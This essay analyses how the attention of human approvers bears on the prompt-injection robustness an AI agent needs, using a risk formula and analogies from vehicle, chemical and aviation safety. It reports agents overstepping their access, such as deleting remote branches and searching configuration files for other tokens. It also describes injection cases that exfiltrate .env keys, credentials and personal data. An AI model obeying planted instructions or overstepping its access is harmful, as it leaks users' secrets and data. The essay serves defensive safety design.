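# Whether inattentive human supervisors make AI manipulation resistance more or less important

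## What manipulation resistance and human fallback each do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, browsing the web or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Its work requires it to read a lot of material its user did not write, including web pages, emails, shared documents and other people's code. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it can plant instructions meant to divert the agent from its user's task to their own. This is usually called prompt injection.

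Such an attack can fail because the agent disregards the planted instructions, or because a person notices what the agent is about to do and stops it. Developers work on the agent's resistance, but they also rely heavily on the person. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent runs. But people who watch a system that usually works tend to watch it less closely over time. Whoever decides how much resistance an agent needs before release has to assume something about that person's attention, and one can argue that inattention makes resistance matter more or that it makes resistance matter less.

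### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a payment library to a project. The agent fetches the library's setup page, where an attacker has added an instruction to post the project's .env file to a certain web address for validation. Many projects keep their passwords and access keys in this file. If the agent treats the instruction as one more installation step, it writes a command that sends the file to that address. Before the command runs, the product asks the developer to allow or refuse it. The developer might read the command, not recognise the address and refuse. But if this is the fortieth such prompt of the afternoon, the developer might click "allow" without reading it and send the attacker the keys.

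The story is invented, but companies that build agents are familiar with its parts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, uses a file with almost the same planted line as an illustration. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a real attack of this kind. Outside researchers wrote an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. In it, they told the recipient's AI assistant that it had full authorization to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI has since built a check for conversation data that is about to be sent to a third party. It either blocks the transmission or shows the user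 the data and asks for confirmation, so a person may be the last safeguard here too.

An AI agent can obey instructions in a stranger's web page because its language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whatever its source. Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands in web pages, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish them from other text.

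The two barriers in the story are the agent's robustness and the developer's supervision. Robustness, short for adversarial robustness, is the agent's ability to resist deliberate manipulation. The attack success rate, s, is the share of manipulation attempts that lead the agent to attempt the harmful action, whether or not the developer then refuses it. A robust agent has a low s. The supervisor, here the developer, is the person expected to notice and stop the system's failures. The catch rate, h, is the share of attempted harmful actions that the supervisor stops in time, so the miss rate is 1 − h. Human fallback means relying on the supervisor to prevent the harm when the agent fails.

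An agent's s depends on who is attacking and how many attempts they get. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on one standard set of attacks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after a hundred attempts by an attacker who adapts. The figure also differs greatly between models. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran the same 72 attack scenarios against several models. Without additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a public competition in which more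 than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded against every one at least once.

Measuring h requires showing people a dangerous action and counting how many refuse it. Anthropic did this in 2026 with 1,053 paid testers, of whom 143 refused. The overall approval rate is not a substitute. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but most of those prompts concern harmless commands, so even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly all of them.

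One reason h can be low is automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. A developer who approves commands while writing their own code has their attention divided in this way. Approval fatigue differs slightly in that attention declines because the person has answered many approval prompts, not because the system has a good record. A reliable agent that asks permission for everything encourages both complacency and fatigue.

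### Attacks, errors and tricked people

Here, manipulation means an attacker manipulating an AI agent, and resistance means the agent's ability to withstand it. "AI manipulation" can also mean an AI system deceiving or pressuring people, which is a separate subject. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* similarly distinguishes phishing emails, which try to trick people, from prompt injections, which try to trick AIs.

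Some attacks don't fall clearly on either side of that line. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials, encode them and post them to an outside address. Claude followed those instructions in 24 of 25 runs. The outcome matches the story of the .env file, but here the attacker deceived the employee, and the agent carried out its own user's prompt. Anthropic classes this as a direct prompt injection. An agent could have a very low s against planted web pages and still fail here. Sending the command to the employee for approval would have relied on the person who had already been deceived.

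Most of what a supervisor has to catch involves no attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may have followed an injected instruction. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic tests for but had not seen in practice when it drew up the list. The company's incident log includes examples of overeagerness. One agent, asked to clean up old branches of a code repository, moved to delete the remote ones. Another hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

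Robustness, as defined here, reduces only one of the four causes, so a perfectly robust agent could still do every one of these things except follow the injection. The supervisor is meant to catch all of them, usually without knowing which cause lies behind the command on the screen. In principle this doesn't matter, because sending a password file to an unknown address is against the user's wishes whatever prompted it, but in practice some causes produce actions that are harder to recognise as wrong. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Fifty-two is a small sample and a model is not a person, but people would plausibly make the same mistake. According to Anthropic, the reviewer usually detected the danger but misjudged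 whether the user had consented to it, and an overeager deletion looks like something the user might have wanted.

### The comparison with automated vehicle testing

Companies testing automated vehicles on public roads had to deal with inattentive supervisors some years before companies building AI agents did. They put a safety driver in the vehicle who must take over when the automated driving system fails. Uber trained its safety drivers to sit with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The practice continues. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin carried a monitor who could intervene at any moment.

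Supervising an agent closely resembles supervising an autonomous vehicle. In both settings, someone has to watch an imperfect system that fails so rarely that watching feels pointless. Vehicle engineers have also had to write down what they assume about the person watching. Koopman and Osyk (2019) write in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that the safety argument for a road test must cover both the failures expected of the vehicle and how effective human supervisors actually are against failures of that kind. For an agent, these correspond to s and h, and h may depend on how the system fails.

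Safety drivers and developers who approve an agent's actions also differ in ways that affect the expected catch rate in opposite directions. A safety driver has only seconds to react. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. A developer can take ten minutes over an approval prompt or ask a colleague, so slow reactions cannot explain a dangerous approval. The prompt also signals that there is something to check, which a road hazard does not. For these reasons, one would expect a higher catch rate for agents. However, safety drivers are paid to watch, while the developer has other work to finish and the prompt interrupts it.

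The other large difference is that vehicle failures are accidents. A pedestrian steps out regardless of where the safety driver is looking, but an attacker who plants text chooses the failure. The attacker can word the instructions so that the resulting command looks routine, or place them where an agent will read them late in a long task. A catch rate measured on accidental failures may therefore overstate how often supervisors catch deliberate ones.

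### The two answers

Inattention arguably makes manipulation resistance more important. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) observe in *Position* that an attack that fools the model has only partly succeeded while a person can still reject the result. If the person does not look, the attack succeeds. In the .env example, a developer who clicks without reading adds no protection, so whether the keys leak depends on the agent alone. Many users supervise even less than that. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

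Developers can also improve an agent in ways they cannot improve its users. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In one case, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email planted by the attacker caused it to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way and delivered it to all the browser's users. The company could only advise the users themselves, for example to review confirmation requests carefully.

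Those who think inattention makes resistance less important point out that an inattentive person also lets through problems that resistance doesn't prevent. Agents make errors daily, even without attackers, and those errors take effect if nobody is checking. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved ones. This is not the rate across all sessions, and Anthropic does not break it down by cause. A person who approves without reading may also paste in a stranger's prompt, as the phished employee did, and robustness to planted text does not protect against that.

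Limiting the agent's permissions is another safeguard. David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. If the agent in the story cannot read the .env file, or cannot reach unknown addresses, the keys are safe even if the agent is manipulated and the developer is too tired to notice. On this view, a company that discovers its users are not paying attention should first restrict what the agent can access, rather than spend the next six months lowering s from 0.2% to 0.1%.

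### Three meanings of "important"

The two answers conflict less than they seem to because they use "important" in different senses. The word can refer to how robust an agent must be before release, how much harm each further improvement avoids, or whether robustness should take priority over some other safeguard for the next month of effort.

Inattentive supervisors raise the level of manipulation resistance an agent needs. If a company will accept only a certain number of leaks and its supervisors stop fewer of them, its agent must attempt fewer.

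The harm an improvement prevents moves in the same direction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents meet 10,000 planted pages in a year and a developer cuts s from 2% to 1%. The agents then attempt 100 leaks instead of 200. If supervisors catch 90% of attempts, they would have stopped 90 of the 100 eliminated attempts anyway, so the improvement prevents 10 leaks. If inattentive supervisors catch only 10%, it prevents 90 leaks, nine times as many.

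The second answer is strongest on priority, although inattention contributes less to it than one might expect. Suppose the same agents also attempt 1,000 equally harmful actions a year through overeagerness and honest mistakes. With a catch rate of 10%, halving those errors prevents 450 harms, while halving s prevents 90. With a catch rate of 90%, the figures are 50 and 10. Halving errors prevents five times as many harms in both cases, because the miss rate multiplies both kinds of harm alike. Errors take priority in this example because there are more of them, and they would also take priority under an attentive supervisor. Inattention itself can change the order only if supervisors catch errors and attacks at different rates, or if a safeguard such as a tighter permission works without any supervisor.

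## Calculating the robustness an agent needs from the supervisor's catch rate

The harm that manipulation causes in a year depends on how often attackers try, how often the agent gives in and how often the supervisor misses the result. If attackers make N attempts, the agent attempts N·s harmful actions. The supervisor misses a fraction 1 − h of those, so the expected number that take effect is

N·s·(1 − h)

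This product is the residual risk from manipulation, meaning the harm that remains despite both the agent's robustness and the supervisor. Koopman and Osyk use the same product for road tests, where the combined failure rate of vehicle and safety driver includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the driver fails to rescue it.

Now suppose that whoever sets the requirement will tolerate T harmful actions a year. The agent is acceptable if N·s·(1 − h) is no more than T. Dividing both sides by N(1 − h) gives the highest attack success rate it can have:

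s ≤ T / (N(1 − h))

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the two layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that fools the agent is no harder for the supervisor to spot than any other dangerous action. That assumption fails if an attacker can disguise the command or choose a moment when nobody is looking. The rule also holds h fixed while s changes, although people may watch a better agent less closely. Both complications lower the catch rate, so the limits below are, if anything, too generous.

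### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents face 100,000 manipulation attempts a year and the company will accept 10 harmful actions. Both numbers are invented. With no supervisor, the agents can give in to 10 attempts, so s can be at most 0.01%. If supervisors catch 80% of harmful actions, the agents can give in to 50 attempts, because supervisors will stop 40 of the resulting actions, so s can be up to 0.05%.

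At the 13.6% catch rate Anthropic measured in its test of 1,053 people, the permitted s is 10 / (100,000 × 0.864), or about 0.0116%. The agents can therefore attempt between 11 and 12 harmful actions a year, compared with 10 if nobody were watching.

A supervisor multiplies the permitted s by 1/(1 − h), which can be called the relaxation factor. The last column of the table gives the harm that would result if the company released an agent with an s of 0.05%, the level permitted at a catch rate of 80%, and the real catch rate was different.

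| Catch rate (h) | Relaxation factor | Highest permitted s | Harmful actions a year if s is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.05% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.02% | 25 |
| 13.6% | 1.16 | 0.0116% | 43.2 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.0105% | 47.5 |

The factor rises steeply as h approaches 100%. A supervisor who stops half of all harmful actions only doubles the permitted s, while raising h from 80% to 95% quadruples it. Errors in estimating h also matter most when h is high. If a company believes its supervisors catch 95% of harmful actions and they really catch 90%, it will suffer twice the harm it planned for. If it believes they catch 13.6% and they really catch 5%, the harm will be only a tenth higher than planned. A company that relies heavily on its supervisors to justify a higher s therefore needs very good evidence of their catch rate, but a rough estimate is enough if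 it barely relies on them.

Inattention can also raise the requirement only so far, because s never has to be lower than T/N, which is 0.01% in the example, even if the supervisor catches nothing. A company that had counted on a catch rate of 80% and discovers that its supervisors catch nothing needs an agent five times as robust. If it had counted on 13.6%, it needs an agent only 16% more robust.

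A given cut in s prevents 4.3 times as much harm when the supervisor's catch rate is 13.6% as when it is 80%, because 4.3 is the ratio of the two miss rates (86.4% and 20%).

Rearranging the rule gives the catch rate that a particular agent requires, h ≥ 1 − T/(N·s). At the 0.09% rate that Trajectory Labs measured for Anthropic's newest models, there would be 90 attempted harmful actions a year in the example, and supervisors would have to catch at least 89% of them. This only gives a sense of scale, because the test attacks are not a sample of what agents meet in ordinary use.

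The formula gives an average, so a system that meets a requirement based on T can still exceed T in some years. If harmful actions occur independently at an average of 10 a year, about one year in twenty will have 16 or more. A company that wants to stay at or below 10 in nineteen years out of twenty needs an average of about six, and so an s roughly 40% lower than the table permits.

### Credit for drivers in ISO 26262

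Car makers have given credit for human attention in this way for years. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers use it to rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (which includes fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

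The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the system's safety requirements must be. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and below A ordinary quality management is enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the level by adding up the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

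Controllability concerns whether the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time, assuming an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training. *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, from the trade magazine Electronic Design, quotes the standard's definition of C2, under which at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. That is close to a claim that h is at least 90%. For a potentially fatal malfunction in a common situation (S3 and E4), each step of improvement in controllability lowers the integrity level by one step, from ASIL D at C3 to ASIL C at C2 and ASIL B at C1.

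The comparison with s is loose because an ASIL is a category and doesn't specify how many malfunctions a year are acceptable. But the reasoning is the same as in the formula, since engineers require less of the machine when they expect the person to do more.

Supporting a claimed catch rate of 90% also takes some testing. Suppose engineers put drivers through a simulated malfunction and every one of them avoids the crash. If the true rate were 90%, 29 drivers in a row would succeed slightly less than 5% of the time, so 29 drivers without a failure are enough to claim a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. A claim of 95% needs 59 drivers, and a claim of 99% needs 299. If even one driver fails, each claim needs a larger test.

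*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, examined a system that steers to keep a car in its lane. One hazard is that the system switches off without warning. At automation Level 2, where the car handles steering and speed but the driver must be ready to take over at any moment, an engaged driver resumes steering, and the study rated the hazard ASIL B. With a driver who is not engaged, it rated the same hazard ASIL D.

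In the ASIL table, only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives a D. A driver's attention affects neither how bad the crash would be nor how often the car is on a road where it could happen, so the situation rated D would still be S3 and E4 with an engaged driver. For that situation to be rated no higher than B, controllability must be C1 or better. Losing the driver's attention therefore changes the controllability rating from "simply controllable" to "difficult to control or uncontrollable", and the system has to meet requirements two levels stricter.

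Brewer and colleagues support their assumption of an inattentive driver with several reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems, and with simulator experiments in which less than an hour of automated driving added 0.8 to 1.5 seconds to the time drivers took to brake. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels roughly 25 to 45 metres in that extra time. Other studies they cite suggest that a driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. They treated disengagement as foreseeable misuse, so the maker has to design for it even if the manual tells drivers to stay alert.

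Attention doesn't help with every malfunction, however. If the lane centering system steers the car out of its lane, the study assigns ASIL D at every level of automation, including those with an engaged driver. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a harmful action that never produces an approval prompt, so even an attentive developer has no chance to refuse it.

Brewer and colleagues also found that handing control straight back to the driver, a common response to a fault, may stop being safe once the driver is not engaged. Claude Code has a similar fallback. Anthropic says it returns to asking the user for approval when its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The protection this adds depends on whether the user reads the prompts.

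When there is no driver, the credit disappears, so h = 0 in the formula. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 from automation Level 3 upward. Brewer's team assumed C3 for Levels 4 and 5, partly because some of those vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver and cannot apply directly to driverless vehicles. They propose rating the vehicle's backup systems instead, by how reliably they bring it to a safe stop in time. Their rules of evidence would suit a human catch rate just as well. A claimed class has to rest on the lower end of the success rate's confidence interval, not on the average alone, and the claim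 has to state the conditions, the sample size and what counted as a failure.

The confidence interval for the 13.6% figure runs from roughly 12% to 16%, which puts the relaxation factor between 1.13 and 1.19, so the sample size hardly matters. The test conditions matter more, because a company whose users work under different conditions cannot assume that the figure applies to them.

### Credit for operators in chemical plants

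Chemical plants rely on people in a way closer to an approval prompt. An alarm sounds, and an operator has to work out what is wrong and act. Engineers there often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) describes as a simplified method that gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of risk. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by each independent protection layer's probability of failing when needed. For an operator responding to an alarm, that probability is the miss rate, 1 − h, so the calculation has the same form as N·s·(1 − h).

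LOPA practice limits how much credit an operator can get. Even when every factor that affects human error is as good as it can be, Bridges and Clark expect an operator to fail about 5% of the time, and analysts normally round this up to 10%. The rounding halves the relaxation factor, from 20 to 10. Some companies give people no credit because human error rates are hard to estimate and to measure on site.

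Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses similar figures. Its guidance on control systems takes 10% as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly. A plant may get this down to 1%, but no lower, if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring them. If a plant claims that an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold, it must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system and design them to a set integrity level under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from which ISO 26262 was adapted.

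*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with up to a hundredfold reduction. A hundredfold reduction is hard to justify even with a perfect operator, because the alarm itself can fail. In the example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, the hardware alone had a 4.5% chance of failing with ordinary control equipment and a 2.4% chance with safety-rated equipment. With the safety-rated equipment, an operator who never made a mistake would reduce the risk by a factor of about 42.

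The catch rate for agents has a similar ceiling, set by how often the prompt appears. With a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions skipping prompts, and attacks spread evenly across sessions, even users who read every prompt perfectly could catch at most 75% of harmful actions, which gives a relaxation factor of 4. If users who see prompts catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the catch rate over all sessions is about 10% and the factor is 1.11.

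The tenfold credit also has conditions. Bridges and Clark require that a layer be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the trouble, that it be able to stop the harm in time, that the plant maintain it, and that someone validate its claimed failure probability. Maintaining a human layer means practising the response. Where a plant relies on drills as its evidence, each person who might have to respond should do the drill about once a year. If operators do not practise often enough, the analyst assumes that they are certain to fail.

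LOPA analysts apply a strict standard of independence. If one member of a work group makes the mistake that starts an accident, they assume that nobody else in the group will catch it, including its supervisors, because people who work together come to trust one another. By this standard, after an Anthropic employee pasted a phishing prompt into Claude Code, neither that employee's approval of the commands that followed nor a teammate's would count as an independent safeguard.

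HSE lists the conditions a plant must meet before it can claim more than the tenfold credit for an alarm. The operator's response must be simple, obvious and always the same, and the operator must have written instructions and training for it. The alarm must look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active. The plant must also state and check the operator's workload. HSE advises against using alarms of any kind for matters that don't deserve the operator's attention.

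An ordinary approval prompt meets few of these conditions. A request to send a password file to a stranger usually looks the same as a request to list the files in a folder. The user has no written procedure and has probably never practised refusing. Most prompts are for harmless commands, and plant engineers would regard such prompts as alarms that should not have sounded. One advantage is that the user can take time to answer, whereas a plant operator may have only minutes before a tank overflows.

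According to Bridges and Clark, fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20, a badly managed workload by up to 10, and distractions and other faults in the work environment by up to 5. If an operator has the best-case miss rate of 5%, the full effect of a poor workload raises it to 50%, and the relaxation factor falls from 20 to 2. The full effect of fatigue raises the miss rate to 100%, which leaves no credit. These are upper limits, and the arithmetic is crude at the extremes, but it explains why the industry is reluctant to claim the best case. Too little work is also a problem, because a bored operator looks for distraction.

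An analyst using LOPA's usual figure would therefore cap the relaxation factor for an agent's supervisor at 10, and would allow a factor that high only after drills, validation and a workload check. In the example with 100,000 attempts, the highest permitted s would then be 0.1%. Without that evidence, it would be 0.01%, the same as with no supervisor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave pilots credit of this kind when it designed the 737 MAX. The plane's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the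 sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out four assumptions that the company made about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
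- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by adjusting the trim.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. For a stabilizer that keeps moving by itself, this includes flipping two switches that cut off its electric motor.

Assuming that pilots would respond in time, Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which it defined as a remote-probability event that could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft, reduce redundancy or increase the crew's workload. Two classes were more serious, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training, so Boeing had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Boeing's expectations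 of pilots therefore helped set the safety standard for those systems, much as a C1 rating does for a car. The NTSB did not say which class would have been right if Boeing had expected less of pilots.

Boeing did test pilots in a simulator, moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have, and the pilots felt the force on the control column and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that might cause MCAS to activate, such as a wrong reading from the sensor. A wrong reading can also trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in the simulator dealt with the stabilizer movement without any of these alarms.

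On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The stick shaker activated and the instruments disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew countered it and extended the flaps for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

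Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157. Its crew did discuss the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. By then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest, the electric motor was connected again. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

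The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew completed a flight in the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They too countered several movements before the captain used the cutoff switches. The captain then switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it off for good. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The response Boeing expected was therefore possible, but even this crew did not make it immediately. NTSB found that the crews on the three flights all responded differently and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

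The NTSB concluded that those assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. In terms of the formula, Boeing had relied on the catch rate for a problem that occurs in isolation. The faulty sensor both caused the problem and set off other alarms that made it harder to diagnose, so the real catch rate was lowest on the flights where pilots needed to catch it.

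Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA wrote in one guide that the pilot would be assumed to act immediately. In a joint 2002 study, the FAA and the industry had warned that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular system. The NTSB thought that better methods had probably appeared since then, but they were still not a required or common part of certification.

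The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany the failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed. It asked for the same for other airliners certified in the United States, and for the FAA to alert regulators abroad. It also recommended validated tools for testing assumptions about pilots, rules requiring their use, and cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

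For a coding agent, such a test would begin with the planted web page and let the agent write the command itself. The approval prompt would then go to a developer who is busy with other work and has already approved forty harmless commands that afternoon.

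## What experiments show about people who watch reliable automation

Psychologists have put people in roughly this position since the 1940s. They seat someone in front of a system that nearly always works, arrange for it to fail now and then, and count how often the person notices. People miss many of the failures, for at least four reasons. Their attention weakens the longer they watch, and other work distracts them. A long run of correct performance leads them to trust the system and check it less. People searching for something they rarely find also become more likely to overlook it when it is there, even with unlimited time.

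A developer at the end of an afternoon of approval prompts may suffer from all four, but they need different remedies. A break helps someone who has watched for too long but does little for someone who is writing their own code while the agent works.

### Time on watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and over 25% in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

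In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) concluded that people get worse at monitoring over time because watching takes effort they cannot keep up indefinitely, not because a dull task makes them mindless and they stop trying. They compared two versions of a monitoring task. In the usual version, people pressed a button when they saw the rare signal. In the other, which ought to encourage mindlessness, they pressed it for every ordinary event and held back when the signal came. Performance fell over time in both versions, and people found both demanding and stressful.

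The second version resembles the task of a user answering approval prompts, who presses "allow" on nearly every one and must rarely hold back. But the signal from Mackworth's pointer lasted only an instant, while a prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. The vigilance decrement therefore applies more directly to someone watching an agent's actions scroll past than to someone answering prompts with breaks in between.

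### Competing tasks

People in vigilance experiments usually have nothing to do but watch. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 24 non-pilots who had other tasks as well. The participants used a simplified flight simulator, where they kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the automation failed to correct one, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

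For some participants, the automation handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Supervisors who caught 82% of attacks would let a company accept an attack success rate 5.6 times as high as with no supervisor, while those who caught 33% would let it accept a rate only 1.5 times as high.

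When the experimenters removed the joystick and fuel tasks, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the automation's reliability no longer made a difference. So participants had missed failures because they were attending to the manual tasks, not because the gauges were hard to read.

This result is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's argument in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency arises from competing tasks. They think a similar shift of attention contributes to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other information. The strength of either effect depends jointly on the person, the situation and the automation.

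People can look in the right place and still miss what is there. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 83% failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added, though many had looked straight at it. A developer who reads a command to check whether it will install the library may likewise overlook where else it sends data.

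Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. This counts against relying on a notice that tells users to review each request carefully. Some changes to the work itself do help. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used much the same flight task but had participants monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes midway through the experiment. After the automation resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than those who had never taken over.

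### A long run of correct performance

Even the better automation in the 1993 experiment failed to correct one malfunction in eight, and few companies would release a system that unreliable. Participants also saw enough failures to learn that the automation could fail. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) instead used a single failure, either early or late in a half-hour session. Fewer people noticed it when it came late, so detection declined over time even without repeated failures.

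In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They trusted more reliable systems more and monitored them less well, and at realistic levels of reliability their monitoring was severely impaired. Monitoring also worsened as participants gained experience with the system, and it was poorest on the displays that took the most thought to check. That last result is not encouraging for the supervision of AI agents, because an agent's commands vary much more than engine gauges do.

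It is harder to say how much of this is due to trust. As automation becomes more reliable, people trust it more, but failures also become rarer, and rarity alone could make people miss them. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), which appears to describe the same two studies, also reports that participants with more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse overall. This suggests that trust matters apart from the rarity of failures, although a difference between individuals could have other causes.

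### Rare targets

An airport screener can study an X-ray image for as long as necessary. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, this makes screening unlike the older vigilance experiments, where the signal soon disappeared. It also makes screening more like answering an approval prompt.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images of packed bags. When half of the images contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

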